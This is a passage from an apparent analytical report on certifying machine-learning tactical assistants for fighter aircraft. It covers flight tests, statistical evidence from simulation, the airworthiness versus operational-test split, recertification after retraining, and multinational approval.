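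Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent independently but never had to during the dogfights. The important result for airworthiness is that learned agents flew a fighter close to another aircraft without an accident. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* notes that the Air Force did not disclose who won, but that matters little for airworthiness. DARPA's *ACE* page says the combat manoeuvres continued in 2024.

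The flights still provide little statistical evidence that any one agent is reliable. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of almost 5,000 per flight, so the flights did not all test the same software. Even if one unchanged agent had completed all 21 flights successfully, that would show only, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate was below about 13% per flight.

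The changes were possible because safety did not depend on the agent alone. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory says the design of the X-62A's safety trip system lets the team modify agents after a flight and fly them again within hours without airworthiness problems.

Sensors are another gap. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a test pilot's paper, says that the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. The flights therefore tested aircraft control much better than they tested judgement based on uncertain tracks. The Air Force's VENOM project plans to feed agents sensor data from operational F-16s, which would help close this gap.

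### Centaur on the Gripen E, 2025

Centaur is an agent from the German company Helsing for combat beyond visual range, where pilots rely on sensors to find their opponent. Osborne reports in *Helsing And Saab-Developed Artificial Intelligence Flies Gripen* that its developers used reinforcement learning. Saab (2025) announced three flights with Centaur on its Gripen E fighter, the first on 28 May. The pilot handed control to Centaur, which manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire. Flying the aircraft resembles functions (c) and (d), while the cue is closer to (b), which only recommends.

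The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that Sweden's defence procurement agency funded the project and that the third flight, on 3 June, was against a crewed Gripen D. According to Breaking Defense, Centaur tracked the other aircraft using sensor data. This is an important step beyond having perfect information about the other aircraft's state, although a test opponent from the same air force is much easier to prepare for than an enemy with jammers and decoys.

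Accounts of the first two flights differ. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* says that the team conducted them "via a simulator" and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands in the third. But an official quoted by Janes said that a Gripen E took off with Centaur on board on 28 May, and Saab said that the aircraft gave control to Centaur. Most likely, the aircraft flew and its first opponents were simulated. An authority would need the flight records to determine when the pilot moved the controls and when Centaur did, because a pilot who follows commands can also correct them without anyone noticing.

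Airframer's *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat* (2025) mentions a safety pilot on standby. The three flights showed that a manufacturer can put a learned agent into a modern production fighter and let it control the aircraft under supervision. Three flights are far too few to show how often the agent fails, and permission for a supervised test does not cover routine squadron use.

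### Flights reported in 2026

In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that the X-62A had made missile-evasion flights. The missiles were presumably simulated, since nobody would fire a live one at a crewed test aircraft. The aircraft's response was real, but any error in the missile model would have affected both the agent's training and its test.

The learned interceptor flew eight engagements against a moving virtual target as well as the six against a stationary one. The study describes the controller's transfer from simulation to flight as successful. It also found that the agent had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second while earlier test flights supplied only 10 to 20, a mismatch that an authority would want to know about.

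### What 100,000 successful engagements leave open

If an agent completes 100,000 independent simulated engagements without an unsafe result, the 3/n rule limits its failure rate to about 3 in 100,000. That limit applies to the simulated population. If a share u of real engagements lies outside what the simulator represents, the overall rate is

p = (1 − u) · p_inside + u · p_outside

The simulations say nothing about p_outside, so in the worst case it is 1. With u at 1%, the limit becomes

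0.99 × 0.00003 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%, more than 300 times the simulated figure.

| Simulated engagements, none unsafe | Limit if the simulator represents everything | Limit if it misses 0.1% | Limit if it misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.103% | 1.003% |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 0.1% | 1% |

Beyond 100,000 engagements, simulating more hardly changes the last two columns. The developers also have to justify the value of u. To show with 95% confidence that u is no more than 1%, they would need about 300 representative real engagements in which the simulator missed nothing important. If the agent itself flew those 300 engagements without an unsafe result, the developers could already conclude, with the same confidence, that its failure rate is no more than 1%. In the worst case, the simulations would therefore add no evidence beyond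 the flights.

The worst case is very pessimistic because an agent will not fail every time it meets something new. Suppose about 60 tests in conditions outside the simulator produce no unsafe results, and so support a limit of 1 in 20 in those conditions. The overall limit then falls to about 1 in 1,900. A ground monitor that also works in those conditions could help achieve this. As with a red team's attacks, it is hard to choose 60 tests that represent what an enemy might do.

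Another advantage of the validation flights over flights of the agent is that pilots can fly many of them without the agent on board. The data also remain useful for checking the simulator after the agent changes.

### Ways to close the gap

Developers can randomise the simulated aircraft's weight, the drag, the wind and the sensor delays from one engagement to the next, so that the agent doesn't depend on exact values. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023) warns that agents can fail in environments only slightly different from the one they learned in. Pope and colleagues left randomisation for future work. Randomisation helps only if the real value lies within the range. Varying the interceptor's update rate between 40 and 50 updates a second would not have prepared it for 10 to 20. Randomising parameters also can't prepare an agent for a kind of decoy that the simulator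 doesn't contain.

In **hardware-in-the-loop testing**, engineers connect the aircraft's real computer to the simulator. This would expose slow updates, late answers and differences between processors before anyone flies. These tests should count towards certification of timing and integration, but the air and the enemy are still simulated.

**Live aircraft against synthetic opponents.** The real aircraft experiences real weather and control delays, but the opponent exists only as data, so the two can't collide. These flights can also help isolate the cause of a failure. The interceptor's developers at first couldn't tell whether failed attempts came from the controller or from poor perception of the target. A virtual target let them test the controller by itself. Because such flights leave out perception of a real target, they earn little credit for perception, which needs testing against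 real targets and realistic deception.

**Operation in the background.** The assistant runs on ordinary flights and records what it would have done, without showing anything to the pilot or touching the controls. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA's draft allows such "shadow operations" to collect real-world data. At two recommendations an hour, function (b) would produce about 40,000 a year across the fleet used earlier, 100 fighters that each fly 200 hours a year. If none was unsafe, the limit would be about 7.5 in 100,000, based on real sensor data.

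Those recommendations are hard to judge. If the assistant recommends a left turn and the pilot turns right, nobody sees the result of the left turn. Engineers could replay the engagement in a simulator from that moment with the left turn, but the simulator would have to generate the other aircraft's reactions, so the result would again depend on the simulator.

False alarms, an important error for (d), are much easier to count. In peacetime training without real missiles, every turn (d) would have started against a supposed live missile is a false alarm. A year without one would put an upper bound of about 1.5 per 10,000 flight hours on the false-alarm rate, but it would not show whether (d) reacts correctly to a real missile.

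## Does an airworthiness approval say that the tactical advice is good?

An airworthiness approval means that the aircraft is acceptably safe to fly with the assistant on board, not that the assistant's tactical advice is good. Function (b), which recommends a manoeuvre, can meet every requirement behind that approval and still advise a turn that gets the fighter shot down. Operational test, in which ordinary military users try a system on realistic missions, assesses whether the advice helps. The US Air Force published some encouraging results for AI advice in 2025 and 2026, but they come from experiments with planning tools on the ground.

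### Four judgements and who makes them

Before pilots use the assistant in combat, an air force has to know whether the aircraft is safe to fly, whether the manufacturer has delivered what the contract specifies, whether the assistant is effective, and whether using it is lawful. Different people make these judgements from different evidence.

| Judgement | United Kingdom | US Air Force | Germany | Main evidence |
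|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to fly | Military Aviation Authority | Technical Airworthiness Authority | Bundeswehr aviation office | Hazard assessment, development records, flight tests |
| Meets the contract | Ministry of Defence procurement staff | Program office, with developmental testers | Bundeswehr procurement office | Acceptance tests against specified values |
| Effective | Royal Air Force test and evaluation squadrons | Air Force operational testers, with Pentagon oversight of selected programmes | Air force users, in an operational trial | Realistic missions, validated simulation, pilot surveys |
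| Lawful to use | Ministry of Defence lawyers | Air Force lawyers | Ministry of Defence lawyers | Intended use, expected effects, test results |

A contract for (b) might require its recommendation to match an instructor's choice in 90% of 1,000 recorded situations and to appear within a second. Procurement staff can check both requirements without knowing whether the instructors chose well.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the US Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, gives operational testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The testers also keep an independent test set that the developers never see. It shares no examples with the developers' data and includes unfamiliar situations and erroneous inputs.

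The legal review covers only whether the system is lawful, and a lawful recommendation can still be a poor one. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, including the UK and Germany, to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. An evasive turn is not an attack, so lawyers may find little to review in function (b). They would have more to examine if (b) recommended intercepts or if function (a), the threat display, sometimes marked airliners as threats, because the system would then influence whom the pilot attacks. In the case of the display, they would need to know how often it makes this error and whether the pilot has another way to identify the aircraft.

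### How a safe aircraft gets shot down

Suppose the fighter is at 25,000 feet when its radar detects a missile coming from the north. Function (b) recommends a 5 g turn to the west, and the pilot follows it. The display shows the recommendation on time, the pilot keeps full control, and the turn stays within every limit on altitude, load factor and fuel. But the turn takes the fighter towards a second enemy aircraft, whose missile destroys it.

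In Britain this loss would normally fall outside air safety. The Defence Safety Authority's *ARFF Glossary of Terms*, which is for airfield fire services, defines air safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to people. The definition includes airworthiness but "does not address survivability in a hostile environment". US accident statistics also leave out aircraft lost to direct enemy action.

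The same error can therefore be recorded as an accident or as a combat loss. If (b) mistakes a decoy for a missile and recommends a descent, the pilot may hit a hill, and accident investigators will examine the assistant. If the descent instead brings the fighter within range of a missile battery that shoots it down, the air force records a combat loss.

### Who should answer for a tactical mistake?

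There are good reasons to leave tactical errors to operational testers and commanders. Airworthiness engineers are not experts in air combat, and they may not have access to intelligence about the enemy's newest missile. Commanders also accept danger deliberately, so a turn towards the enemy may be good advice if it protects a tanker behind the fighter. Airworthiness authorities also do not approve tactics manuals, even though a bad manual can lead to lost aircraft.

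As with the net safety benefit, counting only the harm would be misleading. Suppose that over 1,000 engagements, bad advice causes one crash into the ground and 30 losses to missiles, while good advice saves 50 aircraft. An airworthiness authority would count only the crash, but operational testers should find a net gain of 19 aircraft. If the authority counted all 31 losses and none of the aircraft saved, it might reject an assistant that keeps pilots alive.

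British rules already give commanders a formal way to accept risk. The Ministry of Defence's *RA 1210* makes senior officers called duty holders personally accountable for risks to life in the flying they oversee. They must reduce each risk as far as reasonably practicable, then weigh the remaining risk against the expected benefit. Issue 9 of the rule adds that "what is Tolerable may differ in peace or war".

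It also grades risks by severity and likelihood. The earlier example, in which the assistant's errors killed one pilot in 25 years, would be a low risk. One death every five years would be a medium risk, and a more senior officer would own it. The UK Ministry of Defence replaced Issue 9 with Issue 10 in June 2026, so these details may have changed.

The opposing view is that excluding enemy action makes sense only for dangers that come from outside the aircraft. Function (b) can put a fighter that was in no danger into a missile's path before the pilot has time to check the advice. If the airworthiness assessment covers only hitting the ground and exceeding structural limits, the authority will have examined only the less likely ways this function could kill someone.

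Leaving tactics to operational test also works only if somebody does the testing. In May 2025 the Defense Secretary ordered the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By September it had 45. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some had finished testing or ended. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast acquisition route that an air force might well choose for a tactical assistant.

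The reorganisation also eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and staff reported gaps in electronic warfare expertise. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the GAO, the congressional audit office, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle. It identified a risk but did not report any case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault. The individual services still run their own operational tests, so the assistant could still be tested despite the reduced oversight.

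For (b), the boundary is better drawn by the cause of the bad advice than by what destroys the aircraft. Suppose the assistant recommends turning towards a missile in 40 of 10,000 test engagements. Engineers trace 10 cases to late radar tracks and 3 to a conventional program that confuses left and right. These 13 cases are malfunctions, and the airworthiness authority should deal with them even if an enemy fires the missile. In the other 27, the network received correct data but scored the wrong turn highest. Since no written requirement defines the right turn, engineers can't cleanly separate a malfunction from poor judgement in these cases.

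The authority can handle those 27 cases without becoming an expert in tactics. It could approve the installation but keep (b) switched off in combat until operational testers have reported on the advice. It could also reject any safety argument that depends on a tactical benefit nobody has measured. The testers would then still judge the tactics, and an airworthiness approval would not replace their judgement.

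### Why good advice is hard to recognise

A pilot can follow good advice and be shot down, or follow mediocre advice and survive. Suppose the best turn against a certain missile saves the fighter 70% of the time and a mediocre one saves it 50% of the time. Testers would need about 90 engagements with each turn to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The better choice also depends on the opponent. If a left turn works 80% of the time against aggressive opponents and 30% against cautious ones, and a right turn works 50% of the time against both, left is better only when more than 40% of opponents are aggressive. An air force can't know that share before a war, and the enemy can change it once the war starts.

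Experts can judge the advice without waiting for outcomes, but they disagree with each other, as they do when they label training data. If two instructors choose the same turn in only 80% of situations, an assistant that matches the first instructor 80% of the time agrees with him or her as often as the second instructor does.

### Four ways to measure advice

| Measure | What testers learn about (b) | How it can mislead |
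|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | Whether experienced pilots find the advice sensible | The raters may share a mistaken tactic |
| Simulated exchange ratio | How many enemy aircraft are lost for each friendly one | The result depends on the simulated enemy and ignores the mission |
| Calibration | Whether advice shown with 80% confidence works about 80% of the time | Well-calibrated advice can still be unhelpful |
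| Trials with and without the assistant | How much it improves the pilot's results | Small trials are inconclusive, and pilots learn between runs |

When losses are few, a small difference in them can change an exchange ratio a lot. Thirty enemy aircraft lost for ten friendly ones is a ratio of 3 to 1, but with eight friendly losses it would be 3.75 to 1. The ratio can also favour the wrong behaviour, because an assistant that recommends flying home at the first sign of danger may avoid all losses without completing any missions.

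Calibration matters because pilots will use the stated confidence to decide whether to trust a recommendation. Testers can combine calibration and usefulness in the Brier score:

(1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated chance of success, and oᵢ is 1 if the advice works and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An assistant that always states 60%, and whose advice works 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A second assistant states 90% in half of the engagements and 30% in the rest, and its advice works at those rates. Its advice also works 60% of the time overall, but it scores 0.15 because it tells the pilot when the recommended turn is unlikely to work. Testers can calculate either score only from engagements in which the pilot follows the advice.

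Trials with and without the assistant come closest to what an air force wants to know. Suppose pilots using (b) win 60 of 100 simulated engagements. With p̂ for the observed share of wins, n for the number of engagements and z = 1.96, the 95% interval for the true win rate is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p̂ = 0.6 and n = 100, this gives an interval of about 50% to 69%. If 100 engagements without the assistant produce 50 wins, the estimated improvement is 10 percentage points, but its interval runs from about −4 to +24, so the assistant might be making the pilots slightly worse. Testers would need about 385 engagements in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement from 50% to 60%.

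These calculations assume independent engagements. If ten pilots fly ten each, and results from the same pilot have a correlation of 0.2, the 100 engagements provide only about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval for the win rate widens to about 44% to 74%. Testers should recruit more pilots instead of asking the same few to fly more, and should vary which condition comes first so that practice doesn't favour one of them.

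### What official guidance and experiments measure

The US Department of Defense wants operational testers to measure how often an AI-enabled system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended and how quickly it responds. They must also assess whether users can predict its actions, notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. For (b), testers could measure whether pilots react in time by counting how many bad turns they refuse. But the department's manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it would not cover a version of (b) trained by reinforcement learning in simulated dogfights.

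Testers will have to rely partly on simulation. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) accepts that live tests cannot cover every combat scenario and calls for statistical comparison of simulated and physical results. The F-35's operational test, for example, used a simulator for dense enemy defences that testers could not reproduce in the open air. The report also says that surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys suit those questions, but pilots' approval of tactical advice does not show that the advice is good.

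In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which software companies' tools proposed plans for battle managers. In the second, the tools answered in under ten seconds with accuracy similar to people's, according to the Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One tool's recommendations were 70% valid, and the Air Force estimated that a single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90%. At 70% validity, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones for staff to find. A general involved in the project acknowledged to Breaking Defense that not all of the AI's plans would have worked.

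In the third experiment, in September 2025, six company teams and one Air Force team worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems such as planning long-range strikes and moving aircraft between bases. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. People took about 19 minutes, while the tools took less than one.

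This comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Henley also does not give the number of plans behind the 97%. If the figure came from 29 of 30 plans, the 95% interval would run from about 83% to 99%. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, described other limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under stress, and they used unclassified approximations of real data. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the whole briefing package so its software could use it. Ohlund said none of the company tools was ready for operational use.

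The published scores rate the plans but do not show how they would fare against an enemy who reacts. One officer who took part called some of the AI's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Such outputs are much less useful to the pilot in the earlier missile engagement, who has 2 seconds and must act on the first answer, than to a battle manager, who can spend a few minutes finding the flaws and then fix them.

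## Must the assistant be certified again after retraining?

Tactical advice goes out of date when an enemy changes its missiles or methods, so an air force will want to retrain the assistant often. Each retrained model needs a new approval, because the evidence for the previous approval came from a model with different weights. The authority need not repeat the whole certification, but with a neural network it is hard to tell which parts can safely be skipped. Fast updates look realistic for function (a), the threat display. For the functions that recommend or fly manoeuvres, they look realistic only if conventional software limits the harm a bad update could do.

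### Minor and major changes

Under EU civil rules, a change to a certified design is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on mass, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. The guidance in EASA's *21.A.90A Scope* treats a change as major if, among other things, it affects a function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, or if the applicant wants to show compliance by a method EASA has not previously accepted for such a change. By analogy, retraining (b), (c) or (d) is a major change, because a wrong manoeuvre can destroy the aircraft. Retraining (a) might be major the first time, when the method is new, and minor after that.

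Under the software guidance, a change to the executable code of the two most critical levels is normally major, unless it is only "a variation of a parameter value within a range already verified". A network's weights are parameters, but retraining doesn't qualify for this exception, because verifying a range means showing that every value in it is acceptable. In the two-unit network described earlier, changing one weight moved an enemy on the fighter's tail to the bottom of the list. With 5,569 weights, nobody can check all the combinations.

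Britain uses almost the same test for military aircraft. The latest issue of the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 5820* adds the armament system to the characteristics that a minor change must not affect, which matters if (b) also recommends when to fire. The authority's *Type Airworthiness Engineering (TAE) 5000 Series Regulatory Articles* (2026) dates that issue to 29 May 2026. The official responsible for the aircraft type's design, or a design company if the authority has given it that privilege, classifies the change and can approve it if it is minor. For a major change, the official applies to the authority, which decides whether to check the evidence itself. The authority can also reclassify a change.

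Retraining assistant (b) would be hard to classify as a minor change even without the armament clause. The air force wants the update because it changes how the fighter behaves in combat, which is an operational characteristic.

### Why change impact analysis works poorly for networks

A change impact analysis determines which evidence is still valid. EASA requires applicants to identify every area that a change affects and the investigations they must repeat. If engineers raise the altitude of a landing-gear warning from 500 to 600 feet, they follow the recorded links from that requirement to the code and the tests, then repeat perhaps a dozen tests out of thousands.

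A network has no such links. Take a very simple threat scorer that adds an aircraft's nearness x₁ and its closing speed x₂:

score = 1 · x₁ + 1 · x₂

The assistant gives a distant, fast decoy (x₁ = 0.2, x₂ = 0.8) a score of 1.0, but the developers want the score to be 0.32. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this changes both, to 0.8 and 0.2.

| Track | x₁ | x₂ | Old score | New score |
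|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Fast attacker at medium range | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.40 | 0.64 |
| Aircraft close behind | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The new data described one decoy, but after retraining the display highlights a different real aircraft. A larger network can more easily change its response to one case while preserving the rest, and developers usually retrain on the old data as well as the new. Both reduce the side effects, but neither helps engineers find those that remain.

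Experiments with language models suggest that the side effects of retraining can be large. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) gave models narrow updates, such as extra medical training, and compared their answers to multiple-choice questions before and after. Only about 7–36% of the changed answers were in the subject the update targeted. One medical update changed 9.9% of answers on other subjects while accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the disruption. These models have at least 1.5 billion parameters and do a very different job from a small tactical network, so the percentages don't carry over to one.

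### How two models with 99% accuracy can disagree

Suppose the old and new versions of (b) each choose wrongly in 100 of 10,000 test cases. If they make the same mistakes in the same cases, they never disagree. If they fail in different cases, they disagree in 200, or 2%. They can't disagree in more, because at least one of them must be wrong whenever their answers differ:

disagreement ≤ error rate of old model + error rate of new model = 1% + 1%

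In the worst case, the update introduces 100 new errors and removes 100 old ones, and the accuracy stays at 99%. The example fleet, which receives 40,000 recommendations a year, would then get 400 new mistakes a year. Pilots would still distrust the assistant in situations where it no longer fails, and would have no experience of its new weak spots.

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that were identical except for their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. The researchers then trained a new model with a penalty for departing from the old one, and an extra penalty where the old one was right. In a test with a smaller network, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% of images and left the error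 rate almost unchanged.

Nobody has found a reliable way to predict the remaining flips. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested several warning signals, such as low confidence, and found that the best one depended on the task and the update. According to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), an updated model may also still give the right answer for an input but lose its robustness to small changes in it. A repeated accuracy test would miss this, so the developers of (b) would have to repeat the stability and robustness tests too.

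### Days for data, months or years for software

Air forces already update mission data quickly. These files contain things like the radar signatures of enemy aircraft. Saab's *How Gripen E’s upgradability is making aircraft ‘generations’ obsolete* claims that a signature recorded by one fighter can be in every Gripen by the next day. Software usually takes much longer, as DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* and a presentation by a Saab manager, which Valpolini reported in *Flexibility*, show:

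| Update | Interval | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| F-35 software 30R06 | 13 months from first test flight to fielding | All planned functions included |
| F-35 software 30R07 | 13 months | Some planned functions missing |
| F-35 software 30R08 | More than 45 months | Not yet fielded in September 2025 |
| Gripen E development software | About 4 weeks between versions | For test aircraft, not customers |
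| Fastest safety-critical addition to Gripen E | 7–8 days | The manager's estimate |
| Gripen radar signatures | By the next day | Saab's claim |

The F-35 intervals cover development and testing as well as approval, so certification alone does not explain them. During the 2025 fiscal year, operational testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on software version 30R08, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. The Pentagon's test office blamed inadequate integration testing and regression testing, which checks whether changes have broken existing functions. If conventional software has this problem, approving learned software faster would be risky.

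Saab has also claimed that it could upgrade the Gripen's AI decision support across a whole fleet within hours of an enemy changing tactics, according to Acquisition Talk's *How the Saab Gripen fighter can rapidly develop and deploy software* (2022). That may be enough time to install an update, but a retrained model needs more checking than a new radar signature does. The signature is one more entry in a table that engineers can check, whereas retraining can change how the model treats every existing entry.

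### Separating tactical from flight-critical software

According to Aviation Week's *Adaptable Software At Heart Of Future Gripen*, when one central computer runs many integrated functions, even a small change can require recertification because it might affect something critical. Saab says the Gripen E avoids this by separating the 10% of its code that is flight-critical from the 90% that is tactical. Engineers can then add tactical functions without recertifying the flight-critical part.

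ARINC 653, an avionics standard, describes a common way to separate programs that share a processor. The operating system gives each program its own memory and a fixed time slot. For instance, flight control might get 20 of every 50 milliseconds and the assistant 10. If a new version of the assistant runs too slowly, the operating system interrupts it when its slot ends, and flight control still runs on time.

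This separation works well for (a), since a faulty threat display can't disturb the flight controls. It helps less with (b), because the bad advice reaches the aircraft through the pilot. For (c) and (d), the assistant must send manoeuvre commands across the boundary, and a command can be dangerous even if it arrives on time and in the correct format. The flight-critical side would need to contain the ground monitor and the load-factor limit, neither of which should change when the model does. In every case, the new tactical software still needs its own approval.

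### Approving a family of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a precedent for approving updates to medical devices before they exist. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer describe the planned modifications, how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one, though other changes may still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

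A plan for (b) might allow retraining on recordings of new missile types, provided the network keeps the same inputs and the same eight manoeuvres. It would not cover a new sensor or a harder turn. The developers could also declare, before training, the situations in which the advice is supposed to change. Usama and Qadir propose that developers publish a digital fingerprint of this declaration so that nobody can alter the declared situations afterwards. An auditor would then compare the old and new models in all other situations.

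This comparison is especially useful for tactical advice because nobody has to know the best turn. If the two models agree in 3,000 representative situations outside the declared region, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the rate of changed advice there. In practice, the limit may have to be looser. Usama and Qadir certified a limit of 5% for their language models, and only after training them to imitate the old model's answers outside the region. Even perfect agreement would only preserve the old model's advice, including its mistakes.

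RA 5820 has no provision for such a plan and requires every change to be approved before it is implemented. The Military Aviation Authority could perhaps agree in an MCRI to treat updates within a plan as minor. That would suit (a), and also (b) when it is used for unhurried tasks such as route planning. For (c) and (d), a plan could cover retraining only while the monitor and the pilot's means of interrupting stay the same. The plan would also miss some of the most urgent updates, because the enemy's next decoy may not resemble anything in it.

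### Regression tests, staged release and rollback

Automated tests can shorten the work for all four functions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of high-value tests that runs whenever the model changes. *RADE* (2026) adds a fresh set that reflects new conditions. For (b), the developers might fix these limits before retraining:

- No recommendation takes the fighter below 500 feet in 100,000 simulated engagements.
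- No critical case that the old model handled correctly goes wrong.
- Advice changes in no more than 0.5% of recorded situations outside the declared region.

The tests should compare the versions case by case because, as *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) warns, regressions and repairs can cancel out in a total. The developers must also limit how many models they submit. If an unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing and they submit 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming independent results. Passing the tests could be enough for (a) but would be one part of the evidence for the others.

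In a staged release, a few aircraft receive the new model first and can return to the old one. This works best for (a), and for (b) in training. It finds frequent faults but will probably miss rare ones. Four fighters that each fly 200 hours a year would receive about 133 recommendations a month. If 1 in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance of seeing one that month would be about 12%. For (c) and (d), the first dangerous turn could kill the pilot before anyone orders a rollback. Two fighters running different versions in the same formation might also respond to a missile by turning towards each other. If the air force retrained the model because the enemy had learned to deceive it, a rollback would restore that weakness.

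### Releasing an update before the evidence is complete

RA 5820 lets the Military Aviation Authority issue a restricted certificate when compliance is incomplete but the evidence shows adequate safety for the intended use. Such a certificate might permit a retrained assistant (b) only above 10,000 feet. The official responsible for the design must also tell the duty holder about a major change, so that the duty holder can review the safety case.

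In a war, commanders may want to go further and accept a risk that the airworthiness evidence does not yet support. Suppose a new missile destroys four fighters a month and an update to (b) would halve these losses. Waiting 13 months for full approval would mean losing 26 aircraft that the update would have saved. Even if the hurried update caused one crash a month, monthly losses would still fall from four to three. But if it caused those crashes and did nothing against the missile, losses would rise to five.

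This route could be used for any of the functions, but the argument for it is strongest for (b) and (d), which can save an aircraft from a missile. It is hard to justify for (c) if the pilot could fly the recommended turn by hand. The regression tests should come first even in an emergency, because a commander needs some evidence to estimate the benefit.

### Monitoring the assistant in service

A frozen model can perform worse over time. Its inputs may drift away from the training data, for example because a new enemy aircraft flies faster than those the model was trained on. The right answer can also change while the inputs look the same, for example when the enemy fits a longer-range missile to an old aircraft.

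Software can look for the first problem by comparing recent inputs with the training data. Suppose 5% of the training tracks were faster than 600 knots, but 8% of the last 1,000 tracks are. If the tracks are independent, the expected random variation is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

so a rise of 3 points is strong evidence of drift. If the 1,000 tracks come from only 50 engagements and the tracks within each are nearly alike, the variation is about 3 points, and the rise could easily be chance. The second problem doesn't show up in the inputs at all. The air force would have to learn about the missile from intelligence or from its own losses.

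Updates elsewhere in the aircraft can cause drift too. If new radar software smooths the tracks more heavily, turns appear in the assistant's input data later than they did in training. The change impact analysis for the radar should therefore include the assistant, even though the model hasn't changed.

The aircraft should automatically record every recommendation, along with the model version and the pilot's response. On the F-35, pilots sometimes have to reset mission systems in flight. DOT&E reports that the maintenance system can't log these resets automatically and that pilots have tended to underreport them, so the reliability figures look better than they should. Pilots would be even more likely to forget bad recommendations they had ignored.

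### Why learning during flight is the hardest case

All these routes require a finished version that engineers can test before pilots use it. A model that learns in flight has no finished version, which is one reason authorities are cautious about adaptive systems. If the model changed once a second, the example fleet would produce 72 million versions a year. Under RA 5820, each would arguably be a design change needing prior approval. Aircraft that started with the same model would soon have different ones, and an enemy could deliberately train one of those models to behave badly during a fight.

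The ground monitor would still keep (c) and (d) from flying too low, but it would not detect if the tactics got worse. For now, it makes more sense to record data in flight, retrain on the ground and release the result as a new frozen model.

Regulators might certify a narrower form of adaptation sooner. The assistant could correct a radar's distance error by up to 10 metres in either direction while the network's weights stayed fixed. Developers can test this single correction value across its whole range, which is much closer to what EASA's exception for verified parameters allows.

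## Who would certify a fighter built by several nations?

Each nation that flies the fighter would certify it for its own air force, probably using evidence that the partners produce together. European states have harmonised much of the procedure, but each still makes the final decision for its own aircraft. Conventional multinational aircraft have entered service this way, sometimes late. A machine-learning assistant would make the process harder, because partners may refuse to share training data and may each want to retrain the model.

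### Why states keep the decision

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty governing international civil aviation, requires countries to accept each other's airworthiness certificates if they meet its minimum standards. It excludes aircraft used in military, customs and police services, so Britain has no general duty to accept an Italian finding that a fighter is safe.

Governments also want to decide for themselves how much danger a mission justifies. Canadian officials explained their system for handling risk at a conference of the EU's European Defence Agency in October 2025. Engineers and operational staff agree on a plan to control a risk, but accepting what remains is "ultimately an operational command decision", which a foreign regulator can't make for a Canadian commander.

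Countries define airworthiness differently. India's authority told the same conference that airworthiness includes the ability to "fulfill mission requirements", and listed survivability and mission success alongside safety. If function (b) recommends a manoeuvre that gets a fighter shot down, an Indian reviewer could therefore treat this as an airworthiness problem, whereas a British one normally would not.

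### What the European requirements harmonise

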